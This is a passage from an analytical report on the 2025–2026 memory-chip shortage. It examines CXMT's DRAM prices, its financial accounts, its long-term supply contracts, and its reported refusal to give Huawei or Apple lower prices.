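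Other estimates are higher. In October TrendForce relayed outside reports that prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). But revenue grew by only 24.5% in the third quarter, so an average price rise of 40% would mean that makers shipped about 11% fewer bits. That is unlikely, because they were running their factories as hard as they could. The higher figures may describe particular products or customers better than the whole market.

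The second figure comes from China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026), which attributed to TrendForce a "five- to seven-fold increase" in memory prices since the start of 2025. TrendForce's quarterly changes allow a rough check. Multiplying the low and high ends of each range from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 gives:

low: 1.10 × 1.45 × 1.90 × 1.58 × 1.13 ≈ 5.4

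high: 1.15 × 1.50 × 1.95 × 1.63 × 1.18 ≈ 6.5

By this calculation, ordinary DRAM cost between five and seven times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second quarter of 2025. That agrees with China Daily's figure, although the newspaper's comparison starts a few months earlier and may include NAND flash. Three of the five multipliers are forecasts, so the agreement supports the estimate but does not confirm it.

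The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported a much smaller rise. DRAM prices had set a record for ten months running and were more than double their level at the end of 2025, according to 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which cited Nikkei on 2 December. TrendForce's changes imply that prices rose about fourfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2026. Some of the difference may come from the starting point, because prices climbed quickly during the autumn of 2025 and by the end of December were already well above the quarter's average. Nikkei and TrendForce may also track different products.

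### The open market as an alternative

Spot prices matter to a buyer in Huawei's position because it would have to buy on the open market if its suppliers turned it down. In February 2026 a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $820–950 on contract and $2,200–2,500 on the spot market, according to data from the research firm CFM in GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). A supplier could have doubled its contract price and still charged less than the spot market.

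By August, high prices were putting buyers off and spot trading was thin, but prices still edged up, according to TrendForce's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* that spot prices fell in November, with DDR4 the weakest, as sellers cut prices to clear their stock and buyers waited for further reductions.

On 27 November, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, according to 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. That is $5.34 a gigabit for DDR4 and $3.77 for DDR5. DDR4, the older memory, which CXMT had been discounting in 2025, still cost about 40% more per gigabit than DDR5 after DDR4's price had begun to fall.

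Contract prices were still rising at the end of November, though more slowly. The price of ordinary PC memory had risen for eight months in a row to a record, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). Some Chinese companies had started to postpone purchases because memory was too expensive, and TrendForce expected smaller increases in 2027.

### How CXMT closed the gap

CXMT's prices rose faster than the market's in late 2025. Wang and colleagues estimate that its average selling price rose by 63% in the third quarter, 68% in the fourth and 57% in the first quarter of 2026, reaching about 4.3 times its level before the three increases. Over the same three quarters, TrendForce's figures show ordinary DRAM prices rising to between 3.0 and 3.4 times their starting level.

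At the end of that period, CXMT's average price was still 5–10% below those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the same model. If we work backwards from that gap, CXMT would have been between a quarter and a little over a third cheaper than the market in the second quarter of 2025. This estimate is rough because an average selling price also rises when a company sells more of its expensive products, and CXMT was replacing DDR4 with newer memory at the time. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore have come from a change in what CXMT sold.

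All of the catching up happened in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's average price rose by 57%, while the market's rose by 90–95%. Server memory led the market's increase that quarter, and CXMT sells mainly phone memory, so its smaller increase doesn't mean it was being generous to its customers. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that CXMT was using new power to raise prices faster than other suppliers.

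In July 2026, TechNews' *DRAM 售價與全球三大廠相差無幾，中國長鑫存儲放棄低價搶市策略* (2026) reported that CXMT's prices had nearly reached those of the three leaders. The report came from the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, whose article draws on SemiAnalysis, so it probably repeats the estimate by Wang and colleagues. They expect the gap between CXMT's average price and the leaders' to widen again during 2026, because the leaders sell more server memory, which is more expensive.

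Better corroboration comes from people who buy and sell the chips. The person close to Samsung who spoke to Yicai said the price gap between CXMT and SK Hynix was less than 10% for some phone memory, and sometimes almost zero. Several memory module makers at the Computex trade show said CXMT's DDR5 cost almost as much as the leading chipmakers', according to Wccftech's *CXMT’s ‘Cheap’ DDR5 Is a Myth, Memory Vendors Tell us at Computex*. CXMT appealed to these companies because it had chips to sell.

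TrendForce's August findings on phone memory support this. Samsung had raised its prices so much in the spring that it needed only a mid-single-digit percentage increase in the third quarter, and TrendForce expected SK Hynix and CXMT to seek larger increases to catch up. So CXMT was still charging less than Samsung for phone memory, its largest business, when Reuters published its article.

### The comparison with Samsung's server module

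For server memory, however, Reuters's sources said CXMT charged more than Samsung, whose price for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module was roughly $1,240. The module holds 512 gigabits, so Samsung's price was about $2.42 a gigabit. The sources would not disclose CXMT's price, so the size of its premium is unknown.

A large premium over Samsung's price might not have been a premium over the market price. Samsung's July price of $1,240 was only 9% above what sellers were charging in March, according to Counterpoint, which expected the module to reach about $1,500 in the third quarter. If TrendForce's second-quarter forecast had applied to this module, it would have cost between $1,465 and $1,511 by June. Samsung's price therefore looks low for July. A long-term agreement may have held it down, or Counterpoint's forecast may have been too high. If an agreement did hold it down, CXMT could have charged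 more than Samsung just by selling at the current market price.

Contract prices also vary between buyers. In CFM's February data, the highest price for the module was 16% above the lowest, so a difference of a few per cent between two sellers is weak evidence about their pricing power.

Retail listings also support what Reuters's sources said, but they are weaker evidence. On 26 July the Chinese online shop JD listed a 64-gigabyte server module with CXMT chips at 18,999 yuan, about 2% more than the 18,595 yuan it listed for versions with Samsung or SK Hynix chips, according to KOCPC. The CXMT module's price, about $2,800, was more than twice Samsung's contract price, so much of the retail price reflects something other than what the chipmaker charges large customers. Notebookcheck noted that much cheaper options were on sale.

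If CXMT did charge more than Samsung for an equivalent module, perhaps Samsung had no more to sell at $1,240 and the premium was another effect of scarcity. A merchant in Shenzhen's electronics market explained it to Yicai this way, saying that CXMT's products cost as much as Samsung's or more, but doubting that this would last if the foreign makers turned back to consumer electronics.

Other customers may have been unable to switch to Samsung even if it had modules to spare. Two people told Reuters that Chinese state-owned companies face restrictions on buying foreign memory. CXMT has leverage over such buyers because its only competition is other Chinese suppliers. But the unnamed buyers in the Samsung comparison may have included neither state-owned companies nor Huawei. If Huawei could not buy from Samsung either, Samsung's price of $1,240 would not have limited what CXMT could charge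 Huawei.

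## What CXMT's accounts show

The claim that CXMT charged more than Samsung for a server module comes from unnamed people. CXMT's own filings give its revenue and profit, and its average price changes up to 2025. The company's auditor has checked the annual figures but not those for the first half of 2026. The filings cover CXMT as a whole, so they don't show what Huawei paid. But they help distinguish higher prices from higher sales, and they indicate whether CXMT could afford to lose an order.

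### The July share offering

CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. Press reports gave very different sums for the offering because they were describing different things. According to the issue notice in the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026), CXMT needed 29.5 billion yuan, or $4.3 billion, for its planned projects. At 8.66 yuan a share, the basic offering came to 57.9 billion yuan, or about $8.5 billion at the mid-July exchange rate, close to the commonly quoted $8.6 billion. The banks could also sell up to 15% more shares, which would bring the total to 66.6 billion yuan. Chen gives this total as the amount CXMT raised, so the banks evidently sold all the extra shares.

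CXMT raised more than twice what its projects required, and by then its operations were bringing in even more. They generated 131.2 billion yuan in cash in the first half of 2026, up from 4.3 billion a year earlier, according to 长鑫科技's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the half-year summary filed under CXMT's Chinese name. With that much cash, CXMT can wait for a buyer to accept its price, which it could not do in 2023, when it was writing down unsold chips.

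### Revenue and profit

In 2025, its first profitable year, CXMT earned 1.9 billion yuan on revenue of 61.8 billion. It ended the year with accumulated losses of 36.7 billion yuan, then earned more than twice that amount in six months.

| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Profit attributable to shareholders (billion yuan) | Change in average price | Change in bits sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
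| Q3 2025 | 16.6 | −2.9 | +63% | About +10% |
| Q4 2025 | 29.7 | 7.2 | +68% | About +6% |
| Q1 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 | +57% | +11% |
| Q2 2026 | 99.5 | 52.8 | +58–83% | About +7–24% |
| Q3 2026 | 118.7 | 54.4 | +8–18% | About +1–10% |

Some of the revenue and profit figures are the difference between two published totals. Wang and colleagues estimated the price changes up to the first quarter of 2026. For the next two quarters, the table uses TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM and phone memory, because CXMT's half-year summary gives neither prices nor volumes. Wang and colleagues also estimated the 11% change in bits for the first quarter of 2026. The other changes in bits are the revenue growth that remains after accounting for the price change.

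CXMT's second-quarter revenue was well above its own forecast. In late May, 中国证券报 reported that the company expected revenue of 110–120 billion yuan for the first half. CXMT had already booked 50.8 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast implied 59–69 billion for the second. Actual second-quarter revenue was 99.5 billion. Companies about to sell shares often forecast cautiously, so the gap does not prove that prices jumped in June, but it is consistent with Reuters's account that CXMT was still raising prices that spring.

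Revenue rose another 19% in the third quarter, but attributable profit rose only 3%. This is poor evidence that CXMT's pricing weakened, because attributable profit also depends on tax, share awards to staff and the division of profits with other investors. CXMT directly owns less than a third of two important subsidiaries and controls them through voting agreements. It counts all of their revenue as its own, but most of their profit belongs to other investors. In the first half of 2026, CXMT made 117.1 billion yuan before tax, of which 77.6 billion was left for its shareholders. Profit before tax is therefore a better guide to what it earned from selling chips.

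### How much of the growth came from prices

A chipmaker's revenue is its average price multiplied by the number of bits it sells. CXMT disclosed both for 2023 and 2024. In 2023 its average price fell by 43.5%, but it sold 92.6% more bits, so revenue from its main products rose by about 9%. In 2024 the price rose by 55.1% and CXMT sold 72.6% more bits, so this revenue was nearly 2.7 times that of 2023. In 2025 the average price rose by another 33.7%. Total revenue was about 2.6 times that of 2024, which implies that bits sold roughly doubled.

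Until the middle of 2025, CXMT was growing largely because it was making more chips. In the second half of the year, rising prices became the main cause of growth. By the first quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was about 5.5 times its level in the second quarter of 2025. Wang and colleagues estimate that prices rose to 4.3 times their earlier level, which implies that CXMT sold only about 27% more bits.

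News reports usually compare the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. On that comparison revenue rose by 719%, to about $7.5 billion, which is a factor of 8.19. To split it, we also need to know what happened to prices between the first and second quarters of 2025. Figures from the research firm Omdia, which CXMT cited to the exchange, show that market prices fell by 9.5% in the first quarter of 2025 and recovered only part of the loss in the second. Prices therefore rose by less than 10.5% between the two quarters. If CXMT's prices followed the market's, the split for the full year is roughly:

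revenue (8.19 times) = price (4.3 to 4.75 times) × bits sold (1.7 to 1.9 times)

Higher prices alone would have lifted CXMT's quarterly revenue from 6.2 billion yuan to between 27 and 29 billion, while higher sales volume alone would have lifted it to only 11 or 12 billion. If CXMT had sold only 40% more bits, its prices would have had to rise almost sixfold, which is more than the available estimates support. The calculation is approximate because CXMT was moving from DDR4 to the more expensive DDR5 in early 2025, so its average price may have risen faster than the market's.

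CXMT gave much the same explanation in its July listing announcement, naming the shortage as one of the main reasons for its growth since mid-2025. It also said that AI itself accounted for a fairly small part of its revenue.

### Margins compared with the larger makers

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. CXMT has reported it in two ways. When chips in stock become worth less than they cost to make, CXMT writes down their value. If it later sells them, it records the lower value as their cost, which makes them appear more profitable than they were. The table therefore also gives CXMT's margin without this effect. All the figures come from CXMT's first reply to the exchange.

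| Gross margin | CXMT, as reported | CXMT, without the write-down effect | SK Hynix | Micron | Samsung (whole group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −3.1% | −34.3% | 35.0% | 45.2% | 37.1% |
| 2023 | −1.9% | −112.7% | −1.6% | −9.1% | 30.3% |
| 2024 | 5.6% | −4.0% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 38.0% |
| First half of 2025 | 13.0% | 5.0% | 55.4% | 37.7% | 34.9% |

In 2023 CXMT's reported margin was almost the same as SK Hynix's, but excluding the effect of write-downs, CXMT's chips cost it more than twice what customers paid for them. Samsung's figures are a poor comparison because they include phones, televisions and household appliances.

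In the first half of 2026, CXMT's gross margin was 85%, the highest among China's listed memory companies, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Companies that build memory modules from other firms' chips had margins of 47–59%, and a chip distributor had 12%. Most of the gain from higher prices seems to have gone to CXMT, which owns the factories that make its chips.

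Prices can explain almost all of this improvement. In the first half of 2025, CXMT spent about 95 yuan to make chips that it sold for 100. Wang and colleagues' price estimates imply that the same chips would have sold for 430 yuan in the first quarter of 2026. If they still cost 95 yuan to make, the margin would be 78%. Under TrendForce's forecasts for the second quarter, it would rise to 86–88%. Weighting the two quarters by revenue gives about 84% for the half-year, very close to the actual figure, without assuming any reduction in CXMT's costs.

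Operating margin, which also deducts research and administrative costs, allows a closer comparison with the larger makers. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's operating margin for the first quarter of 2026 at 70%, compared with 73% for SK Hynix, 81% for Samsung and 84% for Micron. Samsung's figure must be for its memory business, because the whole group could not earn a margin that high.

CXMT's lower prices and higher costs explain much of the gap between its margin and those of Samsung and Micron. It charged 5–10% less than the leaders and, according to Wang and colleagues, spent over 30% more to make each bit of DDR5. Applying those differences to Samsung's and Micron's margins gives a margin of 73–78%. Research spending may account for some of the remaining gap, since CXMT has less revenue to spread it over.

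SK Hynix sells much more HBM than CXMT, which helped it reach a gross margin of 60.4% in 2025, against CXMT's 37.8%. Once ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM, CXMT's operating margin came close to SK Hynix's, even though CXMT's technology was more expensive to run.

CXMT was probably even more profitable in the second quarter. If its operating margin was 70% in the first quarter, its half-year profit implies a pre-tax margin of about 82% in the second. SK Hynix's operating margin was almost 80% in the third quarter, according to Chen. These margins are very high for any manufacturer, but CXMT's were not unusual for a DRAM maker in 2026, and a company can earn such margins without special power over a particular customer.

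### Market share

CXMT's share of the world's DRAM revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 10% in the second, according to Counterpoint figures in China Daily's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026). Chen gives 9% for the third quarter, which is comparable because it is also Counterpoint's figure for revenue share.

The accounts fit this pattern. CXMT's revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter, while the market's grew by 57%. In the third quarter, CXMT's revenue grew by 19% and the market's by 24.5%, according to TrendForce. Counterpoint rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the decline in CXMT's share may have been well under a point. Still, CXMT was no longer gaining market share in the quarter when its dispute with Huawei became public.

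Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025 and had 13% of the wafer capacity. Yet its revenue was only about 5% of the total for the four largest makers. CXMT got fewer bits from each wafer than its rivals did, and it sold cheaper kinds of memory.

CXMT's one-tenth share of the world market may also understate its importance to Chinese buyers. China bought just over a quarter of the world's DRAM by value in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Yole that CXMT cited. If that share still held in mid-2026 and CXMT sold everything at home, it supplied about 40% of what China bought, with most still coming from other makers. CXMT's exports would lower the 40% figure, but buying by American data centres has probably reduced China's share of world purchases since 2024, which would raise it.

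### What CXMT disclosed about its customers

CXMT's replies to the exchange describe how it priced its chips before the boom. For the same product at the same time, it generally gave some discount to customers that bought a lot or were important to it. In 2022, for example, a distributor identified as "Customer G" bought large amounts of phone memory at reduced prices.

CXMT's earlier practice of charging its largest buyers less makes it more believable that Huawei once had a discount to lose, as WinFuture reported. It also makes it harder to say what price would be fair to Huawei. If Huawei was one of those buyers, it would have had reason to expect a lower price than smaller customers paid, and paying the same as them would be a loss of standing.

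Most of CXMT's largest customers were distributors, which usually paid before delivery, while companies that bought directly could often pay later. CXMT said some manufacturers preferred to buy through distributors because they wanted credit, reserve stock or a particular intermediary. Huawei might have bought through distributors for the same reasons, so even a full list of CXMT's five largest customers might not include it.

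Direct sales became more important in the first half of 2025, when two buyers, "Customer C" and "Customer A", sharply increased their orders of DDR5. Servers accounted for nearly half of CXMT's direct sales in that period. Huawei makes servers and could be either customer, but so could one of the cloud companies that CXMT named.

Some customers also own part of CXMT. Alibaba Cloud held 3.85% of the shares at the end of June 2026. Its share of the half-year profit was about 3 billion yuan, which offset a little of what it paid in higher prices. CXMT did not list Huawei among its largest shareholders.

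A premium charged to Huawei alone would be very hard to detect in these accounts. If Huawei accounted for a tenth of CXMT's sales and paid 10% more than comparable buyers, CXMT's average price would be only 1% higher, and that average was rising by more than 50% a quarter. A change in the mix of products could easily hide the difference. The accounts are equally compatible with Huawei having paid less than others until CXMT withdrew its discount.

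### The claim that Huawei took 60% of output

If WinFuture's figure of about 60% refers to value, Huawei's purchases would have totaled about 90 billion yuan ($13 billion) in the first half of 2026.

CXMT's sales in the first half of 2025 make a 60% Huawei share of its revenue look implausible. Only about 27% of revenue came from direct sales, so even if Huawei had been the only direct customer, it would have needed to make more than half of its purchases through distributors to reach 60%.

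The kinds of memory that CXMT sold are a bigger problem for the claim. Phones and other mobile devices accounted for 64% of revenue from its main products. Even if Huawei had bought everything else, leaving nothing for the cloud companies' servers or Lenovo's computers, it would still have needed more than a third of the mobile memory to reach 60%. The five phone makers that CXMT named as customers would have had to share the rest with every other maker of mobile devices.

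Huawei's purchases may have grown after June 2025, particularly if it signed the long-term contracts described by Kuai Keji. But HBM could not have added much. Wang and colleagues expected HBM to use about 30,000 of CXMT's 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which is less than 9% of capacity even if Huawei took all of it. To reach 60%, Huawei would have had to displace many of CXMT's existing customers during a shortage, when they were all trying to buy more.

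The 60% figure may originally have referred to something narrower, such as one product or one factory. Or someone may have reversed a claim that CXMT supplies 60% of Huawei's DRAM, turning it into a claim that Huawei buys 60% of CXMT's. Both explanations are guesses. Huawei could still be the largest single user of CXMT's memory with a much smaller share, because CXMT sells to so many companies.

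## How CXMT treats its other customers

Whether CXMT singled Huawei out is better judged from its dealings with other buyers than from its accounts. In the weeks around the dispute, CXMT signed large contracts with Tencent and ByteDance, and it reportedly refused to give Apple a lower price. Nobody has published prices for any of these cases, so outsiders can compare how CXMT behaved but not what each customer paid.

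### The Tencent and ByteDance agreements

Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging service and a large cloud business, agreed in June 2026 to buy more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of server DRAM from CXMT, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT wins $3 billion memory supply deal with Tencent, sources say* (2026). Two of them said the contract lasts up to three years, and the third said up to five. In July, CXMT signed a five-year agreement worth more than $7 billion with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, three people told Reuters for its article on the Huawei dispute. Neither article gave price terms, and it is unclear whether Tencent's contract includes HBM.

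Both contracts are small relative to CXMT's sales. ByteDance's averages at least $1.4 billion a year, which would buy about 1.1 million 64-gigabyte server modules at Samsung's July price. Tencent's averages between $0.6 billion and $1 billion. Together they equal roughly 3% of CXMT's revenue, which was running at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Even if CXMT had sold at half the market price, the contracts would take only about 6% of its output. That left plenty of memory to sell to Huawei, so the contracts can't by themselves explain why CXMT refused a concession.

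A cloud company signs such a contract because it plans data centres years ahead and its servers need memory to run. Without a contract, it may have to pay much higher open-market prices. The bank UBS, in a note cited by Reuters, found that some large cloud companies were committing more than half their volumes for three to five years. Many of these agreements, like Micron's, included advance payments and price limits.

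Smaller buyers were doing the same. Biwin, a Shenzhen company that builds memory products from other firms' chips, announced agreements in March and June to buy about $3.4 billion of memory, according to 王镜茹 (2026) in *存储上市企业多措并举稳定供应链*. Biwin wanted to secure supply and control its costs. Such agreements are risky for a company like Biwin because it has to take the chips even if its own orders disappear. He Li, a fund manager whom 王镜茹 interviewed, advised companies to buy in stages when their customers had not yet approved a product.

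If CXMT agrees to a maximum price and the market goes higher, it earns less than it could have. In return, it has buyers for later years, when its new factories will be open and memory may be cheap again. That protection matters a lot to CXMT, which had to write down unsold chips in 2023. CXMT was also about to sell shares, and a multi-year order from Tencent was good evidence for investors that its revenue would last.

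The contracts also carry a production risk. One person told Reuters that CXMT had low yields on DDR5 in the first quarter. If yields are low again, CXMT will have to supply its contract customers from a smaller output, and other buyers will compete for what remains. Huawei would be among those buyers unless it has a contract of its own.

### Apple's request for a lower price

On 5 August the South Korean outlet *Digital Daily* reported that Apple had tried to negotiate cheaper DRAM from CXMT and failed. CXMT insisted on prices no lower than those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and possibly higher, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *长鑫拒绝苹果压价* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies had already reserved CXMT's output through long-term contracts, so CXMT did not need to accept Apple's terms. A second summary, 每日经济新闻's *长鑫拒绝苹果压价* (2026), identified the product as phone memory, including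 LPDDR5X.

The story spread widely, but it seems to have only one origin. The Chinese newspaper China Fund News took it from foreign media, and a South Korean outlet then repeated the China Fund News report in 권 (2026), *中 CXMT, 애플 가격 인하 요구 거부…삼성·SK하이닉스 반사이익 되나*. The trade rumour that Kuai Keji relayed about Huawei's and Xiaomi's contracts matches the *Digital Daily* account so closely that it is probably the same report. None of these articles names anyone who took part in the talks.

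There is better evidence that Apple and CXMT were talking. Four days later *The Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Apple was testing CXMT's chips and had held early talks about using them in devices sold in China. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026) relayed the story. According to Han's *Apple is only the test* (2026), Apple was still trying to add CXMT as a supplier in late August. So if CXMT did refuse Apple a discount, the refusal did not end the negotiations. TechNode wrote that the price talks had hit a hurdle and that neither company had announced an agreement.

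권 offers a second reason for the refusal. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar calculated that CXMT needs about 30% more wafers than its rivals to produce the same output, because American export controls keep it from using the most advanced lithography machines. According to 권, this makes it hard for CXMT to undercut Samsung and SK Hynix. This explanation would have been convincing in 2024, but at its 2026 margins CXMT could have given Apple a large discount and still made a large profit. The price other customers would pay for the same chips explains the refusal much better.

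Apple, which is famous for extracting low prices, was also unable to get them from its existing DRAM suppliers in 2026. The price it pays Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had risen for three quarters in a row, according to *苹果的买方霸权，第一次在中国失效* (听风译码, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. The commentary also cites a Morgan Stanley report that suppliers wanted Apple's long-term contract prices to follow the higher spot market. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told investors in late July that having more than three DRAM suppliers would help, as 권 reported.

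The comparison with Huawei has limits, because Apple was an easier customer to refuse. Apple would have been a new buyer, and it needed Washington to tolerate the purchase. American rules allow it to buy CXMT's standard chips but not to order custom ones, according to the *Journal*. CXMT could sell those standard chips to any phone maker, so it would lose little if Apple bought elsewhere. CXMT also had reason to be wary of depending on Apple. 听风译码 cites O-Film, a Chinese component maker that got more than a fifth of its 2019 revenue from Apple, then lost that business and made a loss of 1.9 billion yuan in 2020.

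Huawei was a domestic company that CXMT might have expected to serve for decades. If CXMT refused both Apple and Huawei, the most likely common cause is that it could sell everything it made at the market price. The Apple story is therefore evidence that CXMT didn't single Huawei out, but it is weak evidence because it rests on a single unconfirmed report.

### Guaranteed supply at a rising price

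*Digital Daily* reports that Huawei has reserved so much of CXMT's output that Apple can't get a discount, while Reuters reports that Huawei can't get relief from CXMT's price rises. Both can be true if Huawei's contract reserves a volume without fixing the price.

Suppose a customer contracts to buy 100,000 server modules a quarter, starting at the late-2025 market price. The table shows its bill under three sets of invented terms. It uses Counterpoint's module prices of $450 and $927 for the first two quarters and Counterpoint's forecast of $1,500 for the third quarter of 2026.

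| Terms of the contract | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| Price can move up to 20% from the start | $45 million | $54 million | $54 million |
| Price follows the market | $45 million | $93 million | $150 million |

The customer gets the same number of modules in every case. Under the last set of terms, its bill more than triples without CXMT breaking any promise. The customer might well demand relief, and CXMT could answer that it was only applying the contract. Under either of the other two sets of terms, CXMT could charge $1,500 only by breaking or reopening the agreement.

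It is unknown whether Huawei has a contract with CXMT, or on what terms. 听风译码 claims that CXMT's long-term contracts now fix the volume and let the price rise with the market. That would fit the Reuters story well, but the commentary names no source. It is also inconsistent, since another passage says the same contracts lock the price, with a mechanism for adjusting it.

The commentary also claims that these contracts cover more than 80% of CXMT's wafer capacity for the next two to three years. Tencent's and ByteDance's agreements account for only a few per cent, so almost all of the rest would have to come from contracts whose size nobody has reported. This is possible because phone makers buy most of CXMT's output. DIGITIMES reported in *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT* (2026) that Samsung expected to enter 2027 with about 80% of its planned memory production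 under long-term contracts. But other versions of the Apple story are more cautious. In *苹果压价，被长鑫拒绝了*, 孙郁宁 (2026) wrote that Huawei, Xiaomi and others had reserved "a considerable part" of CXMT's capacity.

Xiaomi's experience offers some indirect support for the idea of guaranteed volume at a moving price. Its president, Lu Weibing, told investors that the cost of some minor types of memory had risen almost tenfold, according to *国产存储“双子星”能把手机价格打下来吗？* (雁秋, 2026). On 2 August Xiaomi raised the prices of its Xiaomi 17 phones by 300–500 yuan. If Xiaomi had a long-term contract with CXMT, it didn't protect the company from the price increases. The evidence is weak because Xiaomi's costs also depend on what other memory makers charge, and Lu didn't mention CXMT.

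Long-term contracts also strengthen CXMT's bargaining position with the customers who sign them. Each customer signs to protect its own supply, but that can leave less for the others. Once Huawei has reserved a share of the output, Apple has less to compete for, and CXMT can refuse Apple more easily. Orders from ByteDance and Tencent likewise make it easier for CXMT to refuse Huawei, because CXMT can use many of the same wafers for phone or server memory.

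### Complaints to the industry ministry

Other CXMT customers probably objected to its price rises too. Two people told Reuters that several Chinese electronics and technology companies complained to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2026 about price rises by CXMT and YMTC. The companies blamed the higher prices for delays to their products. The sources would not name the companies, so Huawei may have been among them.

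On 21 April, the ministry's spokesman, Xie Cun, said that higher memory prices were making phones more expensive, according to an English summary, GMT8 Press's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responds* (2026). He promised that the ministry would address supply by encouraging Chinese and foreign companies to invest and by bringing memory makers and device makers together. To keep order in the market, it would guide memory makers to manage their sales channels more strictly and work with other departments against unlawful disruption. Reuters described this as a promise to crack down on hoarding meant to drive prices up.

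A campaign against hoarding would do little to restrain CXMT, even though it sells mostly through distributors. A distributor that holds chips back makes them scarcer and can resell them for more, and the ministry could stop that without changing the price CXMT charges the distributor. It is also hard to tell hoarding from prudent stockpiling. Demingli, another Shenzhen company that builds memory products, held stock worth 29 billion yuan at the end of September, about four times as much as at the start of the year. 王镜茹 reported that the company told investors it was preparing for a large increase in orders. Rising prices had presumably also increased the value of the stock.

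In April, Chinese authorities called in CXMT and YMTC for a second time and sought "strategic support" from them, according to Han in *China intervenes in memory supply; Apple outpaces local smartphone vendors*. That support could have meant more chips for Chinese phone makers, lower prices or both. Contract prices across the market were still rising in November.

China has been tougher on a foreign memory maker. In May 2018, officials from the Commerce Ministry's anti-monopoly bureau met Micron about high DRAM prices, which were hurting PC assemblers, according to Caixin Global's *Regulators Meet With Leading Memory-Chip Makers* (2018). Competition officials can threaten a company with an investigation. The industry ministry's job includes building up Chinese chipmakers, and when Xie promised to keep order, he also promised to support the memory industry. CXMT's high profits pay for the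 factories the ministry wants, which gives officials a reason to tolerate its prices.

### Serving Chinese customers first

Three people told Reuters that the authorities had asked CXMT and YMTC to supply Chinese companies before foreign ones. In principle this weakens CXMT, because it can no longer threaten to sell Huawei's supply abroad. In June, analysts at Korea Investment & Securities thought Beijing might prevent a sale to Apple even if Washington allowed it (Zafar, 2026, *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*). They argued that Chinese factories had moved production from phone memory to server memory and that local phone makers were already short.

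How much this matters depends on the remaining demand inside China. In the earlier invented example, where CXMT and Huawei split the gain equally, another buyer would pay $1,250 for a module. Suppose that buyer is foreign, and the best remaining Chinese buyer would pay $1,230. The government's request then lowers the best price CXMT could get elsewhere by $20, which lowers Huawei's price by $10. In a glut, when Chinese buyers have all the memory they want, losing foreign customers could cost CXMT far more. But in the summer of 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and the phone makers were all competing for its chips.

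The request also concerned who gets the chips, and Reuters did not report that it set a price. CXMT could comply fully by selling to ByteDance at the market rate. The request might help Huawei get enough memory, but it did not entitle Huawei to lower prices than other Chinese companies pay.

The reported limits on state-owned companies' purchases of foreign memory favour CXMT. Huawei is not state-owned, and the limits as Reuters described them may not apply to its purchases. The limits could still raise Huawei's costs, because state-owned buyers that might have bought from Samsung now compete with Huawei for CXMT's output. If those buyers also insist on Chinese memory in the servers they buy from Huawei, Huawei needs CXMT's chips for those orders whatever Samsung charges.

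## How Huawei has responded

Huawei has raised prices as memory has become more expensive, and it is reportedly trying to find or build supplies that CXMT does not control. The price increases reached consumers at about the time of the dispute. *Huawei raises prices despite China smartphone gains, exposing AI cost squeeze* (Li, 2026) reported on 2 July that Huawei planned an increase that month, even though it was gaining share of the Chinese phone market. On 5 August Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, warned that memory costs could push up phone prices across the industry and that makers that kept their old prices risked losing money, according to *Huawei's Richard Yu warns of smartphone price hikes as memory costs soar* (Wang, 2026).

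### What Huawei charges

Huawei raised the price of every version of its Mate 80 phone by 800 yuan ($119) on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, Honor, Other Chinese Smartphone Makers Hike Prices by Up to 20%* (2026). Nine days later Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported much larger price increases for Huawei's AI processors. Huawei sells these processors as accelerator cards, which are circuit boards that combine a processor with its memory and plug into a server.

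| Product | Increase | New price | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Mate 80 (phone) | 11–17% | About 5,500–8,100 yuan | 1 September |
| Huawei Enjoy 90 Pro Max (phone) | 8–10% | About 2,200–2,700 yuan | 1 September |
| Honor Power 2 (phone) | 19–20% | 3,199–3,599 yuan | 1 September |
| Honor Magic 8 (phone) | 5–12% | – | 1 September |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (AI card) | 20–50% | Above 250,000 yuan | Two months to September |
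| Huawei Ascend 950PR (AI card) | About a third | Above 80,000 yuan | Since the start of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (AI card) | About 22% | Above 110,000 yuan | Since the start of 2026 |
| Cambricon 690 (AI chip) | 20–30% | – | Two months to September |

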